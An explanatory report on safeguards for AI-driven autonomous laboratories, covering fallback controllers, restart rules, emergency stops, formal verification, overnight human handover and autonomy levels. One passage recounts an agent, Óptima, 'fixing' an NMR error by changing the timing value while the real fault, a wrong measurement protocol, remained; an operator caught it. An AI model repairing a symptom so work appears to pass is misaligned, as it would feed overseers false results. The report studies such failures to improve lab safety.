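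Researchers have used safe Bayesian optimisation on much hardware outside chemistry. Kirschner and colleagues tuned two particle accelerators in Switzerland, adjusting up to 16 settings under 224 constraints. A separate protection system stops the proton beam if losses exceed a limit, so a wrong prediction would more often have caused lost time than damage. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists uses on drones, a rotary drive, a pendulum and walking robots, and mentions one team that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen surrogate settings. The review uses a chemical reactor to explain the problem, but the applications of the method it lists are from control and robotics.

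### What has run on real equipment

*Safe-SDL* does not measure how well its own safeguards work. Its evaluation cites the LabSafety Bench results described earlier, discusses other laboratory systems that use similar ideas, and leaves deployment results to future versions. It reports no controlled trial comparing a laboratory with and without the transaction scheme or the barrier function, and no rates at which they stop dangerous commands or block harmless ones.

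*Safe-SDL* also argues that no single failure can cause physical harm without passing several independent layers of protection. However, layers that share a sensor can fail together. If a shared temperature probe reads 10 °C low, the digital twin starts from the wrong temperature, the envelope check passes, and the barrier function allows heating in a reactor that is already at its limit. The paper recommends requiring independent sensors to agree before critical operations. A separate temperature switch that cuts the heater's power would also help, since it does not depend on the shared probe or the software.

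Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *Safe-SDL*, published a more detailed design in October 2026. Their software would check each command before sending it, then continuously monitor temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from protected glassware. Monitoring would continue while the laboratory waits for a reaction to finish, when the planner may be idle but the reaction can still overheat. The software would divide each quantity's distance from its limit by a fixed scale and stop the experiment if the smallest result is too low or the data are out of date. If an unknown reaction or another hazard outside the model occurs, the experiment would have to be safely terminated, because the monitor has no rules for it.

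The team has built the basic control engine but has not yet tested its safety on hardware. It plans to introduce faults deliberately, including slipping grippers, lost communication and excess temperature, and measure how many hazardous actions the software stops, how many normal actions it wrongly blocks and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. The team would disable the software safeguards only in simulation or in a risk-assessed setup where the physical interlocks remain active.

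## Fallback, recovery and restart

A laboratory that detects a fault has several options between carrying on and shutting down. Suppose a pipetting robot reports that a tip drew up no liquid. The software can retry the step, or skip that sample and continue with the others. It can return the robot to a known state, for example by discarding the tip and moving the arm to its starting position. It can switch to a simpler controller, or pause and ask a person. Any of these actions is a fallback if the designers chose it in advance for times when they cannot trust the normal decision process.

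A retry helps only if the fault is temporary and the first attempt did no harm. Skipping a sample is usually safe, but skipping a step can spoil every later step. Returning to a known state cannot undo an irreversible step. Switching to a simpler controller works only if it can handle the situation at the time of the switch. A pause is safe only if the experiment can wait.

### A trusted controller in reserve

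The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can prove that it is safe, so the simple one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, serves as a backup. A decision module monitors the equipment and switches to the simple controller before the equipment reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it within its limits. The complex controller can be a learned planner, because the safety argument does not depend on how the planner works. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, which adjust individual commands, Simplex replaces the complex controller altogether.

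The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the reactor reaches its temperature limit, because the reactor keeps warming for some time after the switch. Suppose a reactor must not exceed 100 °C and the designers expect it to warm by at most 2 °C per minute. The simple controller turns off the heat and cools at full power, which lowers the rate of warming by 0.5 °C per minute every minute. A reactor warming at 2 °C per minute then takes four minutes to stop warming and gains 4 °C in that time. If the decision module reads the temperature once a minute, the reactor can gain another 2 °C before the switch, so the module has to switch once it reads 94 °C or higher.

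An unfamiliar reaction that warms the reactor by 4 °C per minute could reach 98 °C before the switch and gain another 16 °C after it, peaking at 114 °C. Doubling the rate of warming quadruples the rise after the switch. A module that also measured this rate would switch at 80 °C and keep the reaction within the limit, provided the reaction did not speed up as it warmed. Many reactions speed up, so designers would need a further margin.

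The laboratory also needs a rule for switching back. If the planner regains control as soon as the temperature falls below the threshold, it may heat the reactor again and cause another switch a few minutes later.

A related method, model predictive shielding, checks each learned action before the machine carries it out. It switches to a backup policy whenever it cannot certify that the machine could still recover after the action (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*).

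### A ladder of fallbacks

Zhong and colleagues' own design, for mobile robots and robot arms, has several fallbacks in a fixed order. A learned model ranks up to 16 candidate movements by their predicted progress and risk. A separate safety check, with no learned parts, removes any movement that would break a limit, such as the required clearance from obstacles. If no candidates remain, the robot works down a ladder of four steps:

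1. Stop, with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the operating envelope.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which at least one movement was permitted.
3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety among them and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take over by remote control and saving the observations for later analysis.

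The robot must always be able to take the first step, so the safety check also rejects movements that would leave it unable to brake in time. The same requirement determines when Simplex switches controllers.

The robot can also fall back, without stopping, to a simpler way of choosing movements. If the ranking arrives more than 300 milliseconds late, the robot relies on the safety check alone. This happened in 0.4% of decisions when the learned model ran on a nearby server.

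Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers must report how often a robot falls back alongside how often it collides, because a robot that stopped constantly would rarely collide but would be useless. They ran 600 simulated episodes with each of several configurations. The table shows the percentage of episodes with each outcome.

| Configuration | Task completed | Collision | Human intervention | Fallback |
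|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 21% | 0% |
| With a simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| With the full safety check | 55% | 4% | 15% | 11% |
| Full safety check, random choice of movement | 31% | 7% | 29% | 12% |
| Full safety check and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 12% | 8% |

Replacing the simple check with the full one reduced collisions from 11% to 4% but nearly doubled the fallbacks. Adding the ranking brought fallbacks down to 8%. The ranking cannot make a forbidden movement acceptable, so it probably helped by steering the robot away from places where every candidate movement was forbidden. The robot that chose at random completed only 31% of its tasks, but judged by collisions alone it would look better than a configuration that used the ranking without any safety check, since it collided in 7% of episodes compared with 9%.

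The fallback ladder did not handle every problem. With the complete system, people intervened in 12% of episodes but the robot fell back in only 8%, so at least a third of the episodes with an intervention triggered no fallback. A robot can get stuck even when it still has permitted movements, if none of them makes progress.

Zhong and colleagues want researchers to report how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, but their own results combine the four steps into one figure. The 8% could therefore be mostly brief stops or mostly calls for help, and the difference would matter a lot to a laboratory running overnight. They also ran all their tests in simulation.

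### Restarting a flow-chemistry robot

Möller and colleagues describe detailed restart rules for RoboChem-Flex, the flow-chemistry robot that La Agente Óptima operated. A program called RoBridge connects the agent to the robot and controls what happens when an experiment stops unexpectedly.

RoBridge first has to establish that the experiment is dead, so it checks in the background and whenever somebody requests the robot's status. If a check is inconclusive, it reports "unknown" and leaves the campaign alone, because destroying a live experiment would be far worse than diagnosing a dead one late. By default, it reports a run as late only once it has taken five times the typical duration, or about five hours on this robot.

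The robot's own software handles the device errors it recognises, so only unexpected faults reach RoBridge. Most of these are temporary, such as a lost connection or a sensor timeout, and disappear when the software reconnects to the equipment. RoBridge therefore restarts the campaign automatically unless the same fault would recur, as it would with a configuration error, an impossible recipe or a programming mistake.

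Möller and colleagues say that two independent budgets limit these restarts, but they explain only one. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, RoBridge stops restarting and waits for a person, whatever the type of fault. It identifies a fault by the type of error and the device or setting involved. It ignores the wording of the error message, because messages contain times and volumes that would make a repeated fault look new.

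A limit on consecutive identical faults does not stop a loop in which two faults alternate. If a pump fails, then a sensor, then the pump again, no fault occurs twice in a row. A second limit, on the total number of restarts, would end the loop.

RoBridge saves the count of repeated faults to disk, so a reboot cannot clear it and let the robot back into the same loop. The count resets only after a successful run or after a person takes responsibility for the equipment.

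RoBridge never resumes an interrupted run. It marks the run as failed, records what happened, and requires the agent to submit it again. This can waste a nearly finished experiment, but it avoids guessing which steps the robot had completed. If RoBridge itself crashes during a campaign, it restarts in an error state and waits for a technician to confirm which vials are in the machine.

When the robot only needs help with its samples, such as an extra vial, RoBridge can pause without ending the run. A technician corrects the layout at the robot's own computer, and the experiment continues.

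RoBridge's rules make restarting the default, so an unanticipated fault leads to a restart unless it resembles a listed exception. This suits small volumes in a flow reactor, where most unexpected faults are brief. A laboratory handling reactions that can run away would need a stricter rule that allows a restart only after faults known to be harmless, since an unfamiliar fault there could be the first sign of danger. Automated tests cover RoBridge's rules on a mock platform and in a dry run of the real software, but they can include only faults that the programmers thought of.

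### A plausible yield that failed its check

Run R0060 on the same robot finished normally and returned a plausible yield of 25.0%. The NMR software marked it as failed because its product peak was too wide, as in the other runs mentioned earlier. Óptima's program then withheld the yield from the optimiser, paused the campaign and exited, while the robot stayed ready for another run.

After an earlier failed run, Óptima's specialist agent had changed the program so that failed measurements neither reached the optimiser nor counted towards the planned total. Without that change, a failed run could have entered the record, as one did on RAISE.

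Óptima let the operator discard the result and ask the optimiser for a new recipe, accept the yield if an NMR expert confirmed it, or repeat the run. The operator ordered a repeat, R0061, which passed with a yield of 48.5%, above the previous best of 36.6%. Accepting the original 25.0% would have ranked this recipe below each of the five runs before it, and discarding the recipe would have lost the best result so far.

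Two runs later, R0063 failed the same check, and so did its repeat. Óptima advised against a third attempt on the grounds that it would depart from a robust measurement policy. The operator requested one anyway, and this attempt passed with a yield of 45.1%, the second-best result at that point. The operator then allowed up to three retries per recipe for failures of this kind, but device faults would still stop the campaign.

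Retries quickly become less useful. Suppose half of all failures are temporary, and a retry clears a temporary failure 70% of the time. The first retry then succeeds 35% of the time. Each failed retry is evidence of a lasting fault, so the second succeeds only 16% of the time and the third only 6%. Each retry on this robot takes about an hour and uses more reagent.

Óptima also had a statistical reason for caution. All three rejected runs gave yields of 25 to 27%, while the accepted repeats gave 45 to 49%. If the instrument caused the broad peaks, the low yields were probably wrong and the repeats corrected them. But if uneven mixing in the reactor caused the peaks, the low yields may have been real, and the retry rule kept only the runs with high yields. Averaged over every attempt, the two recipes gave 36.8% and 32.6%.

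A second measurement of the same liquid could help separate these explanations. A brief instrument fault would probably affect only one of the two readings, whereas a poorly mixed sample should look similar in both. The operator had set the robot not to collect its products, so no liquid was left for a second measurement.

### What AutoDNA corrected

AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has completed a much longer procedure of 11,382 instrument operations, in which it wrote data into DNA, stored it, read it back and recovered it without error. Its language-model agents plan experiments, write the control code and schedule more than 20 instruments. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, an article on the Japanese site WirelessWire News.

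*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives examples of problems the agents fixed. In code for a test that detects genetic material, one agent had left out a reagent transfer, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the omission by checking its code against descriptions of how the instruments work, and added the missing step.

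In another test, three users submitted experiments at the same time, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The scheduling agent paused the second one. The code-writing agent substituted a thermal cycler, which normally heats and cools samples repeatedly but can also hold them at one temperature. It rewrote the procedure for that instrument, and the experiment continued.

In both cases, the software already had the information it needed. The schedule shows when a heater is busy, but a heater that runs five degrees too cold may seem to be working normally. These examples show that agents can repair code and work around occupied equipment, which is easier than recovering from an unfamiliar physical fault.

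During the 163-hour storage run in 2025, the only manual intervention was refilling the reagents. 中村 adds that people also replace consumables and maintain the equipment. In the earlier work, some DNA strands were missing letters, probably because the magnetic beads that held them clumped together. Wu and colleagues left this problem for future work.

In a test strand of eight letters, each addition succeeded 97.7% of the time on average, so about 83% of the copies were complete. The stored message survived such errors because sequencing reads many copies of a strand and the agents' code reserved one letter in eight for error correction. A laboratory can sometimes tolerate errors in this way instead of detecting and repairing each one.

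A single successful run of 11,382 operations does not show how well the system recovers from failures. Without any recovery, each operation would have to fail less than about once in 16,000 attempts for the run to have an even chance of success. The equipment may be that reliable, or the software may have repaired many failures during the run. Counting each type of recovery, as Zhong and colleagues recommend for robots, would distinguish between these explanations.

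Comparing a system with and without its recovery component gives more direct evidence. *BioMaster* makes this comparison for a group of agents that analyse genetic data, running four kinds of analysis five times each, with and without an agent that diagnoses and repairs errors. In the search for mutations, the last stage succeeded in 80% of runs with the repair agent and in none without it. In the comparison of gene activity, every run with the agent finished, while every run without it failed before the genes were counted.

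Most of the benefit came from stopping early errors before they spread to later stages. However, these analyses were purely computational, and a program can repeatedly retry a failed step on the same input file, while a laboratory may already have used up the sample.

### When recovery causes a new error

After a timeout, giving up can be just as wrong as retrying. Suppose the software tells a pump to add 5 ml of reagent and receives no confirmation. If the command never arrived, giving up leaves the vessel without the reagent. If the pump added the reagent but its reply was lost, a retry brings the dose to 10 ml.

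If the second attempt returns a confirmation, the software may record a single dose of 5 ml. The planner then attributes the effect of a double dose to the original recipe and chooses later experiments accordingly. The result looks valid, and the planner's record shows no sign of the error.

One remedy is to give every command a unique number and have the pump ignore any command it has already executed. This works only if the pump's memory survives a restart, and it does not help if the pump stopped halfway through a dose. Weighing the vessel before a retry handles both cases. The software can also specify a final weight instead of an amount to add, so repeating the instruction does no harm.

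Software can also confuse one reply with another. RAISE and Óptima exchange messages without identifying numbers over shared channels, so RAISE's software runs one experiment at a time and checks that each reply names the mixture it requested. After a retry, this check cannot distinguish a late reply to the first attempt from a reply to the second, because both name the same mixture. Confusing them would probably do little damage on RAISE, since both readings describe the same recipe. It would matter more if the software used the reply to decide whether to add another reagent.

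A repair can also remove an error message without removing its cause. In the first run of the flow-chemistry campaign, the NMR instrument rejected an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. The program queued a second run with the same invalid setting before Óptima could stop the campaign. Óptima then had the specialist change the time to 1.6 seconds, one of the values listed in the error message.

The operator noticed that the real mistake was the program's failure to specify a measurement protocol. The instrument had probably used its default, which was intended for hydrogen, but the product had to be identified by its fluorine. The original time of 1.64 seconds was correct for the fluorine protocol. Óptima's first repair would have let the campaign restart with a valid time but the wrong protocol. The robot might then have reported a series of zero yields, and the optimiser would have treated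 working recipes as failures. The operator had the specialist correct the protocol and restore the original time before the next run.

Óptima handled a later fault more carefully. The optimiser took more than four minutes to suggest an experiment, and the program timed out. Before repeating the request, Óptima confirmed that the optimiser held 18 results and no unfinished suggestion, and that the robot was idle. It then wrote a program that would start only if the optimiser still held exactly 18 results and no unfinished suggestion, and that could not reuse the old suggestion from R0060.

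## Shutting down safely and handing over to people

When a laboratory cannot safely retry or restart, it has to stop and wait for a person. Cutting the power can be dangerous, because a reaction can keep releasing heat without electricity and a robot may drop what it is holding. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what should stop, in what order, and what has to keep running.

### Three ways to stop a machine

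IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot manual *Robot stopping functions* sets out:

- Category 0: power to the actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that move the machine) goes off immediately.
- Category 1: the machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on.

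In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, one industrial controller uses the motors to stop the arm and cuts the power after about a second. An arm reaching between glass vessels is less likely to hit one in a category 1 stop, but that kind of stop requires the motors and their controller to be working.

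An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment (JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* reproduces the clause). Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the actuators powered, so they could still move. A laboratory can use category 2 for ordinary pauses, such as holding a plate still while a camera checks it.

The international standard on emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), says that the machine must stop without creating additional hazards, and that whoever presses the button should not have to think about the consequences. The stop lasts until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. ISO also notes that stopping all linked machinery at once can create new hazards, and that some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes and magnetic clamps, may have to keep running. In a chemistry laboratory, cooling equipment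 may also have to keep running.

### When the cooling stops too

Suppose a vessel holds 1 kg of liquid at 60 °C. A reaction releases 100 watts, and a chiller removes heat at the same rate. Warming the contents by 1 °C takes 2,000 joules. Someone then presses a button that cuts all power, including to the stirrer and the chiller. If the vessel loses no heat to the room, the contents start to warm by 100/2,000 = 0.05 °C per second, or 3 °C per minute.

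By the earlier rule of thumb, the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. If the remaining reagent can release another 200,000 joules, the vessel passes 100 °C after about five minutes, even allowing for the reagent used up by then. If all of it reacts, the temperature rises by 200,000/2,000 = 100 °C, to 160 °C.

If the stirrer stops, keeping the chiller on may not be enough, because the liquid near the wall cools while the middle heats up. If the reagents separate into layers, the reaction may almost stop and leave a large amount unreacted. Restarting the stirrer then mixes them all at once and releases the heat in a burst. The rule that a reset must not start the machine gives a person time to check the vessel before stirring resumes, but that person has to know about the danger.

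A better shutdown for this vessel turns off the heater and reagent pump but keeps the stirrer and chiller running, on backup power if necessary. An emergency stop can work this way if the designers leave the stirrer and chiller outside its span of control, which is the part of the machinery the button stops.

The danger also depends on how the laboratory ran the experiment before shutting down. If the robot adds the reagent slowly and the reagent reacts almost as fast as it arrives, little unreacted reagent is in the vessel. With only 10,000 joules left to release, losing all power would warm the vessel by at most 5 °C. Adding a catalyst slowly, as in *Safe-SDL*'s example of a prevented runaway, gives weaker protection because the reagents are already in the vessel and the catalyst added so far keeps working after the addition stops.

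*Safe-SDL* recommends designs in which temperatures stay within the materials' limits even if cooling fails completely. It also recommends rupture disks and relief valves, which open under excess pressure without electricity or software. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, note that autonomous laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the damage. But a small vessel of concentrated reagent can still get as hot as a large one if it loses little heat, and living organisms released in small numbers can multiply.

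### A safe state for each piece of equipment

Equipment is in a safe state when it can be left unattended without harm, and for most laboratory equipment this is not the same as being switched off.

| Equipment | Turn off | Keep running or in place | Risk of simply cutting the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Motors, once the arm is still | Brakes, and the gripper's hold on its load | The arm or its load drops |
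| Furnace | Heating elements | Exhaust and any protective gas, with the door closed until it cools | A hot sample reacts with air |
| Flow reactor | Lamp or heater, then reagent pumps | Cooling and a solvent flush | Reagents stay in the tubing and keep reacting |

A robot arm may be unsafe to approach even when it is still and unpowered. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, warns of energy stored in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders, and of arms that drop when a hydraulic line loses pressure. Most robot arms are electric, which makes them safer and faster to stop, but their grippers often run on compressed air. A gripper that carries chemicals should therefore stay closed when the air supply fails.

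The right shutdown can also depend on the fault. Flushing a 10 ml flow reactor at 1 ml per minute takes at least ten minutes, and the solvent pump has to run throughout. If the shutdown is due to a leak, flushing would pump solvent onto the bench, so all the pumps should stop immediately. The software needs both shutdown sequences and a way to choose between them, but neither may suit an unfamiliar fault.

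### Keeping the safety system separate

A safety instrumented function automatically brings equipment to a safe state when a sensor detects danger, whereas an interlock blocks an action. For example, a temperature sensor, a simple logic unit and a valve could shut off the reagent supply above 90 °C. Nuclear, chemical, and oil and gas plants use such functions (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025, *Safe-ROS*).

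Standards such as IEC 61511, which covers the process industries, keep safety functions separate from the ordinary control system. Dangerous situations often begin when that system fails, and a safety function that relied on the failed part would not work when needed.

Suppose the ordinary temperature control fails once in ten years, and the safety function fails to act one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both occur together about once in 1,000 years. If one control failure in ten also disables the safety function, perhaps because they share a thermometer, that becomes about once in 90 years. In an autonomous laboratory, ordinary control includes the planner, so an agent should have no way to change the 90 °C limit or switch off the safety function.

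### What Safe-ROS proves

A separate safety function can be small enough to check mathematically. Benjumea and colleagues built one for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. An ordinary navigation program drives the robot. A second program monitors distance readings from a laser scanner and requests a stop if anything comes within 5 cm. A third program passes on the navigation commands, or sends a speed of zero after a stop request.

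The team proved one property of the second program:

G(too close → F stopped).

G means "always" and F means "eventually". Whenever the program believes that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. The team also proved that a stop request always overrides the navigation commands. This proof covers a simplified model of the third program, not the Python code that runs on the robot.

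Neither proof shows that the robot stops in time. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second. *Safe-SDL* cites Safe-ROS as an example of verifying a stop within a specified time, but Safe-ROS does not prove this. The program also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the request, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. The published listing of the environment used for the proof generates the belief "stopped" but not "too close". Unless other code generates "too close", the property holds only because its condition never arises.

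In the physical tests, which are more direct evidence, the robot stopped every time the team moved an obstacle into its path. However, the prototype's navigation and safety programs shared a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both programs. The team plans to separate them. It also warns that a robot may stop next to a hazard, which is not a safe state. The prototype starts moving again once the stop requests stop, which the ISO standard would not allow after an emergency stop.

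### A midnight alert at the A-Lab

When an autonomous laboratory stops at night, the person who takes over may be asleep at home. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes overnight handovers at the A-Lab. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient halts the work, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

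A laboratory can rely on a person to handle a fault only if its equipment stays safe for longer than that person might take to respond. Calling someone works for a jam that can wait until morning, but not for a vessel that will pass 100 °C in five minutes. The laboratory also needs a plan for when nobody answers, such as calling somebody else and then shutting down more of the equipment.

Some processes are too fast for people to intervene. Flash Joule heating, which passes a burst of current through a material, can take it above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so *Safe-SDL* argues that its protection has to be automatic. The problem is milder at LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California, where data arrive faster than people can direct the experiments (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024, *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*).

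People who are awake and watching can also miss things. *Safe-SDL* warns that constant streams of data make operators less vigilant and recommends that displays highlight anomalies and hide routine information. False alarms probably make this worse. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 49 alarms for fewer than ten real faults, and a student woken that often might start to ignore the alarms.

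A remote student sees only what the cameras show, and cannot smell a solvent leak, pick up a broken vial or close a valve by hand. Any command the student sends goes through software that may have caused the problem. Tobias and Wahab think people are less likely to intervene in time in cloud laboratories, which run experiments for distant customers, because it is harder to observe what is happening. If software mislabelled or misloaded the materials, they could react before anybody noticed.

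Better sensors can help with some of this. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes stations that use cameras, including infrared and depth cameras, to look for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may be injured or ill. Fires are a particular concern near mobile robots because their lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

Restarting equipment remotely carries its own risk. Some emergency stops use a long wire that anybody along a machine can pull. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), an earlier edition of the standard, advises that the person resetting the stop should be able to see the whole wire or, if they can't, should first inspect the machinery along its length to find out why it stopped. A student with only a few camera views may be unable to make an equivalent check.

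### Six levels of autonomy

*Safe-SDL* proposes six levels of autonomy, which differ in how closely people supervise the work.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0. Manual | People control everything, and the AI advises |
| 1. Assisted | A person approves each step |
| 2. Human-on-the-loop | The AI acts while a person monitors it continuously |
| 3. Bounded autonomy | The AI acts alone within a strict operating envelope, with a person on standby |
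| 4. Supervised autonomy | The AI works for long periods, with periodic checks |
| 5. Full autonomy | The AI works independently, which *Safe-SDL* considers unachievable at present |

Tobias and Wahab use a different scale, which measures how much of the scientific method a laboratory automates. They place the A-Lab at level 4 of 5, but this rating gives little indication of how closely people watch it.

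Under *Safe-SDL*'s rules, a laboratory moves from level 2 to level 3 only after enough operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. It moves down automatically after a safety incident or a violated constraint. It cannot start moving up again until people have found the root cause and verified the correction.

Hundreds of successful operations rule out only fairly common accidents. If each operation has a probability p of an accident, the chance of no accidents in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 operations and p = 1%, that chance is about 5%. So 300 operations without an accident are good evidence that the accident rate is below 1%, but equally good evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

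Targets in safety-critical engineering are much higher still. Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies study of machine learning in such systems, gives a target of one error in a billion. No laboratory could demonstrate that by counting successful runs, and runs with familiar chemistry are weak evidence about unfamiliar reactions. The case for a higher level has to rest mostly on the design, such as using a vessel that can release only a little heat.

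The rule for moving down a level also has practical problems. Level 2 requires continuous monitoring, so a laboratory that drops from level 3 to level 2 at night has to stop unless somebody is there to watch. Automatic demotion could discourage staff from reporting minor incidents if each report leads to a long investigation.

### Few records of accidents

Nobody knows how often autonomous laboratories have accidents, and there appears to be no public register of them. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* argues that safety needs more attention as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident that it says have occurred: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI recommended, robot collisions, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from protocol that compromised biological containment. It gives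 no dates, places, numbers or sources for them.

*Safe-SDL* describes another case, which caused no physical harm. An AI-directed synthesis made the intended product and a ring-shaped by-product with the same mass. Mass spectrometry could not distinguish them, so the system treated the step as a success, continued, and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure.

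Records for ordinary laboratories are also poor. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* found no authoritative database of laboratory accidents and near misses. It cites more than 260 accidents in US chemical laboratories since 2001, most of which caused casualties. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* also reports a lack of data on academic laboratories.

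South Korea, with about a sixth of the US population, recorded 1,380 laboratory accidents between 2015 and 2021 (Kim, Jo and Roh, *Analysis of accidents in chemistry/chemical engineering laboratories in Korea*). Korean law sets the threshold for counting an accident at an injury that needs more than three days of treatment. Much of the difference between the countries probably comes from reporting, and even the Korean figure leaves out near misses.

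Calculating an accident rate for autonomous laboratories would require a count of accidents and the number of runs or operating hours. Without these figures, nobody can say whether autonomous laboratories are safer than ordinary ones, or which safeguards prevent the most harm. A laboratory with no accidents may have good safeguards, or it may have worked only with harmless materials.

Near misses could provide evidence sooner, because they are usually more common than accidents. Frueh reports that Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who served on the National Academies committee, called for transparent reporting of near misses. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that researchers publish error rates for each step, along with how the system failed and whether it recovered. It also calls for testing the stop functions and preparing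 a formal safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for its intended use.

### People as a safeguard and a source of error

Tobias and Wahab argue that autonomous laboratories could make research substantially safer, because people make mistakes, lose attention and get tired. They still want knowledgeable people to approve every experimental plan and all executable code, and a supervisor to be able to stop any run. They do not trust AI enough to leave it in charge of safety, and they want a person to remain legally responsible, since no legal system holds machines liable for damages.

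An explosion at a university laboratory gives reasons both to rely on people and to automate shutdown. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* reports that electrostatic sparks occurred several times the day before in ungrounded metal equipment. A cracking sound came from inside a pressure vessel when somebody pressed a button on its gauge. People noticed a warning that a temperature or pressure sensor would probably have missed, but they did not investigate the cause. The study recommends stopping all work after such a warning. Software could apply that rule more consistently than people do, but only if a sensor could detect the sparks.

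Having people approve every recipe is also impractical in a large campaign. At one minute each, the 36,000 recipes in the Ginkgo campaign would take 600 hours to review, and a reviewer would probably start approving them without reading them properly. It is more realistic for people to review the limits that apply to every recipe, and then examine the recipes least like those the laboratory has already tried.

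People are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to restart after an unexplained stop. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator noticed that the agent had fixed an error message but not the wrong measurement protocol. But people can also weaken a safeguard, as when the Toronto researcher raised the agent's injection limit without a second approval. A laboratory could require a second person to approve any increase in temperature or pressure limits.
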